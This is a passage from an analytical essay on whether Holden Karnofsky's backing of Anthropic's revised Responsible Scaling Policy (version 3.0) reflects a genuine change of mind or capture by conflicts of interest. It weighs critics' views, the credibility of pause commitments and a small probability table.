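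Nobody surveyed employees and outsiders about version 3.0, but their published opinions overlap more than the angry reaction suggests. Habryka called the old policy obviously unworkable and thought abandoning it was right. The researcher davidad, who doesn't work at Anthropic, thought voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024 but no longer did. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and became more positive as they studied it. They moved toward Karnofsky's view on public evidence, without a lab's salary or colleagues. They were less worried than other critics partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

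Several outsiders had predicted the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had called the policy empty from the start. Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause. A prediction market that Habryka set up on the question had fallen to about 0% when thezvi wrote in April 2026. One participant who had disagreed with Habryka about such policies conceded that Habryka's view had held up better.

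The sceptics deserve credit for judging Anthropic correctly. But their success is weak evidence about Karnofsky's reasons, since Anthropic would have dropped the commitment whether those reasons were good or bad. It also doesn't show that the sceptics' own plan would have worked. Habryka had wanted campaigners to ask directly for limits on computing power, and Karnofsky replied that he had seen roughly no political appetite for that.

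People who have left Anthropic have said little about the RSP. Jacob Coxon objected to the race as a whole. Shaya Zarkesh's letter about the staff's bias against rivals is more relevant, because Karnofsky's argument depends on the rivals being fairly bad. Karnofsky himself hasn't left. If he did, he would still have his marriage and his stake, so his later opinions would be a poor test of how the job affected him.

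No third party has reported on the private part of his case. METR's staff, who have had employee-like access since October 2026, could examine how Anthropic decided that its models were below each threshold and whether anyone pressured the people deciding. Karnofsky also has a private document describing circumstances in which he thinks a unilateral pause would be right. If he gave METR a dated copy, outsiders could later learn whether those circumstances had arisen.

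### The case that he learned something

Anthropic tried the original policy for more than two years and learned things that nobody could have known in 2023. The thresholds turned out to be unclear, and passing a test didn't settle how dangerous a model was. Other companies adopted safety frameworks and some governments wrote them into law, but no government required anyone to pause. Anyone who had expected clear thresholds and growing political will should have changed their mind about promises that depended on both.

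Anthropic also announced the change before any model made it necessary, and was criticized for it. If it had only wanted freedom, it could have defined the next safety levels so loosely that it always met them, which Anthropic says it considered and rejected. It could also have kept the written promise and used the escape clause when it would otherwise have had to pause. Williams and Freund think that would have tempted Anthropic to argue that each release added little risk, even when that wasn't true.

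Sam Bowman of Anthropic says the company misjudged what the political environment would look like by now, and that the new commitments still have some weight because third parties can verify more of them. Thomas also thinks version 3.0 is better, but admits to something like grief for the spirit of the first version. He grants that the critics have reason to be angry, and says he was among the employees who acted poorly by making the early promises sound firmer than they were.

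### The case that he was captured

The argument allows Anthropic to continue in nearly any circumstances. If rivals are reckless, Anthropic has to stay in the race to be a good influence, and if they are close behind, stopping would let them overtake it. The journalist Garrison Lovely objects that once a company decides the race is better with it taking part, it can never decide to stop racing. Karnofsky answers that he can imagine situations that call for a unilateral pause, but can't define them well enough to commit to pausing. Outsiders can't tell whether he has any such situations in mind.

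He also treats political will mostly as something that happens to Anthropic. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, I.M.J. McInnis writes that frontier developers are partly responsible for political will, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent years telling readers a pause was unrealistic. Williams and Freund make a milder version of this argument, that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push for regulation harder than it does. A defender in the forum discussion replied that publishing risk assessments and inviting outside reviewers is a way of pushing for regulation.

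If staff are tempted to find that a model is below a threshold because of the consequences of crossing it, the company can weaken those consequences or give the decision to someone without the temptation. Karnofsky's solution, in version 3.0, is mostly to weaken the consequences. The policy requires outside review only for extremely capable models whose reports are significantly redacted. Karnofsky explains that such reviews are new, that few organisations are both competent and free of ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic would find it hard to answer an unfair reviewer without revealing secrets. He wants regular reviews as soon as possible, and Anthropic has since let METR in. Still, someone without a stake might have kept the old consequences until a reviewer was ready.

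Another commenter thought Karnofsky had missed the purpose of a commitment. A nuclear power promises to retaliate to deter an attack, even though retaliating after one would achieve nothing. The commenter argued that a credible promise to pause might likewise have changed how rivals behaved, but that nobody will find out because Anthropic's promise wasn't credible. Karnofsky thinks a credible promise would have pleased the rivals.

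Events have tested that belief a little. By late 2026 employees of several rival labs had signed the letter on pacing AI development, and OpenAI had endorsed it and had stopped training its strongest models for eleven days after a security failure. So some rivals do say they want to slow down together, which one wouldn't have expected from Karnofsky's description of the race in 2025. But endorsing a letter is easy, and an eleven-day stop after a security failure is far from the long pause under a safety policy that he doubted any lab would choose alone.

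### Combining the evidence

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether Karnofsky's support for version 3.0 reflects a legitimate update or capture. The table gives illustrative probabilities for what the tests found, though someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

| Observation | Probability if the update is legitimate | Probability if he is captured | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
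| He argues mainly from public evidence | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| He accepted an escape clause before he joined | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Critics without a stake agree that the old policy was unworkable | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| The change gives his family's company more freedom | 50% | 90% | 0.56 |
| A former colleague reports a bias against rivals that would support the argument | 50% | 70% | 0.71 |

The first three observations overlap, so multiplying all five ratios, which gives about 1.8, overstates the case for a legitimate update. Critics can agree with an argument only if they can see it, so once their agreement has been counted, the argument's being public adds nothing and that ratio should be 1. An argument that sensible people accept in 2026 is also one that Karnofsky could easily have half-accepted in 2023, whatever his motives, so his earlier record should count for less than it would by itself,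 perhaps 1.2. The product is then 2 × 1.2 × 0.56 × 0.71, or about 0.95, which favours neither side.

| Starting probability that the update is legitimate | After multiplying all five ratios | After allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | 19% |
| 50% | 64% | 49% |
| 80% | 88% | 79% |

With these numbers, all the tests together barely change a reader's estimate of the probability that Karnofsky's change of mind was legitimate. Someone who thinks people married to a company's president rarely reach conclusions that hurt it will start and finish near 20%, while someone who has found his judgement good for fifteen years will start and finish near 80%. Both can read everything he has written and still reasonably disagree.

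The evidence is weak because nearly everything he has done fits both explanations. Better evidence would come from a situation where they predict different behavior. Suppose Karnofsky published his document on when to pause, one of its conditions came true, and he then argued in public that Anthropic should stop. If he is 50% likely to do this when his update is legitimate and 10% likely when he is captured, the reader now at 19% would move to about 54%. If the condition came true and he kept quiet, the reader now at 49% should fall only to about 35%, since people keep quiet for many reasons.

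### Sincerity, the argument and the company

People who argued about version 3.0 often treated three questions as one: whether Karnofsky meant what he said, whether he was right, and whether anyone should rely on Anthropic's promises.

He was almost certainly sincere. He had made the main argument in an interview recorded seven months earlier, he disclosed his interests, and a critic who accuses his colleagues of misleading people says he didn't mislead them. But his sincerity hardly bears on whether he was captured, because both explanations compared in the calculation above assume it.

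His argument is convincing about the old policy and less so about the new one. Even Habryka thinks it would be strange for Anthropic to pause only because it had once promised to, though he thinks it should stop scaling and campaign for a general pause for other reasons. But that doesn't justify replacing the promise with so little. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to getting the board's approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Neither would have been a heavy burden, and neither depends on what competitors do. An outsider can judge this without deciding whether Karnofsky's marriage biased him.

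Anthropic comes out worst in this case. Karnofsky started pushing to replace the policy in February 2025. The summary in version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), published on 31 March, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Replacing the policy was only a proposal then, and thezvi confirmed that the board approved the change only shortly before it took effect. But outsiders relied for another eleven months on a commitment that the employee working on it full-time wanted to remove.

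This was also the second time Anthropic had dropped a commitment. Ruben Bloom, whom thezvi quotes, says that employees told him in 2022 that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that after it did push the frontier, they pointed to the RSP as the reason to worry less. Another Anthropic employee argued in a forum discussion that updating a policy is completely different from violating it. That is true, and the employee listed things that would count as violations, such as misleading statements in a Risk Report. But a person deciding whether to trust the company mostly needs to know whether it will stand by a promise that becomes hard to keep.

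Yudkowsky goes further and says he can recall only one exception to the rule that AI companies abandon expensive safety promises when they come due. The ASL-3 safeguards are arguably another, since Anthropic promised them in 2023 and delivered them in 2025, though it describes the cost as reasonable. It has also kept smaller promises. In April 2026 it reported meeting two of the goals in its new safety roadmap, one of which was to launch some research projects. On this record, Anthropic seems to keep moderately expensive commitments and rewrite those that would require it to pause. Habryka wants people to say that the company is "intending" to do things under the policy, instead of saying it is "committed" to them.

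One passage in the new policy may show whether he is right. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says that if it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to double the pace of AI progress, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has such a model and such a lead, so its staff will be under pressure to find that the model is not quite capable enough or that a competitor is close behind. Karnofsky wanted to remove this kind of pressure. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, has been able to ask for an external review of any Risk Report. If Anthropic ever reports that it is almost in the lead, outsiders should check whether the trust asked for a review.
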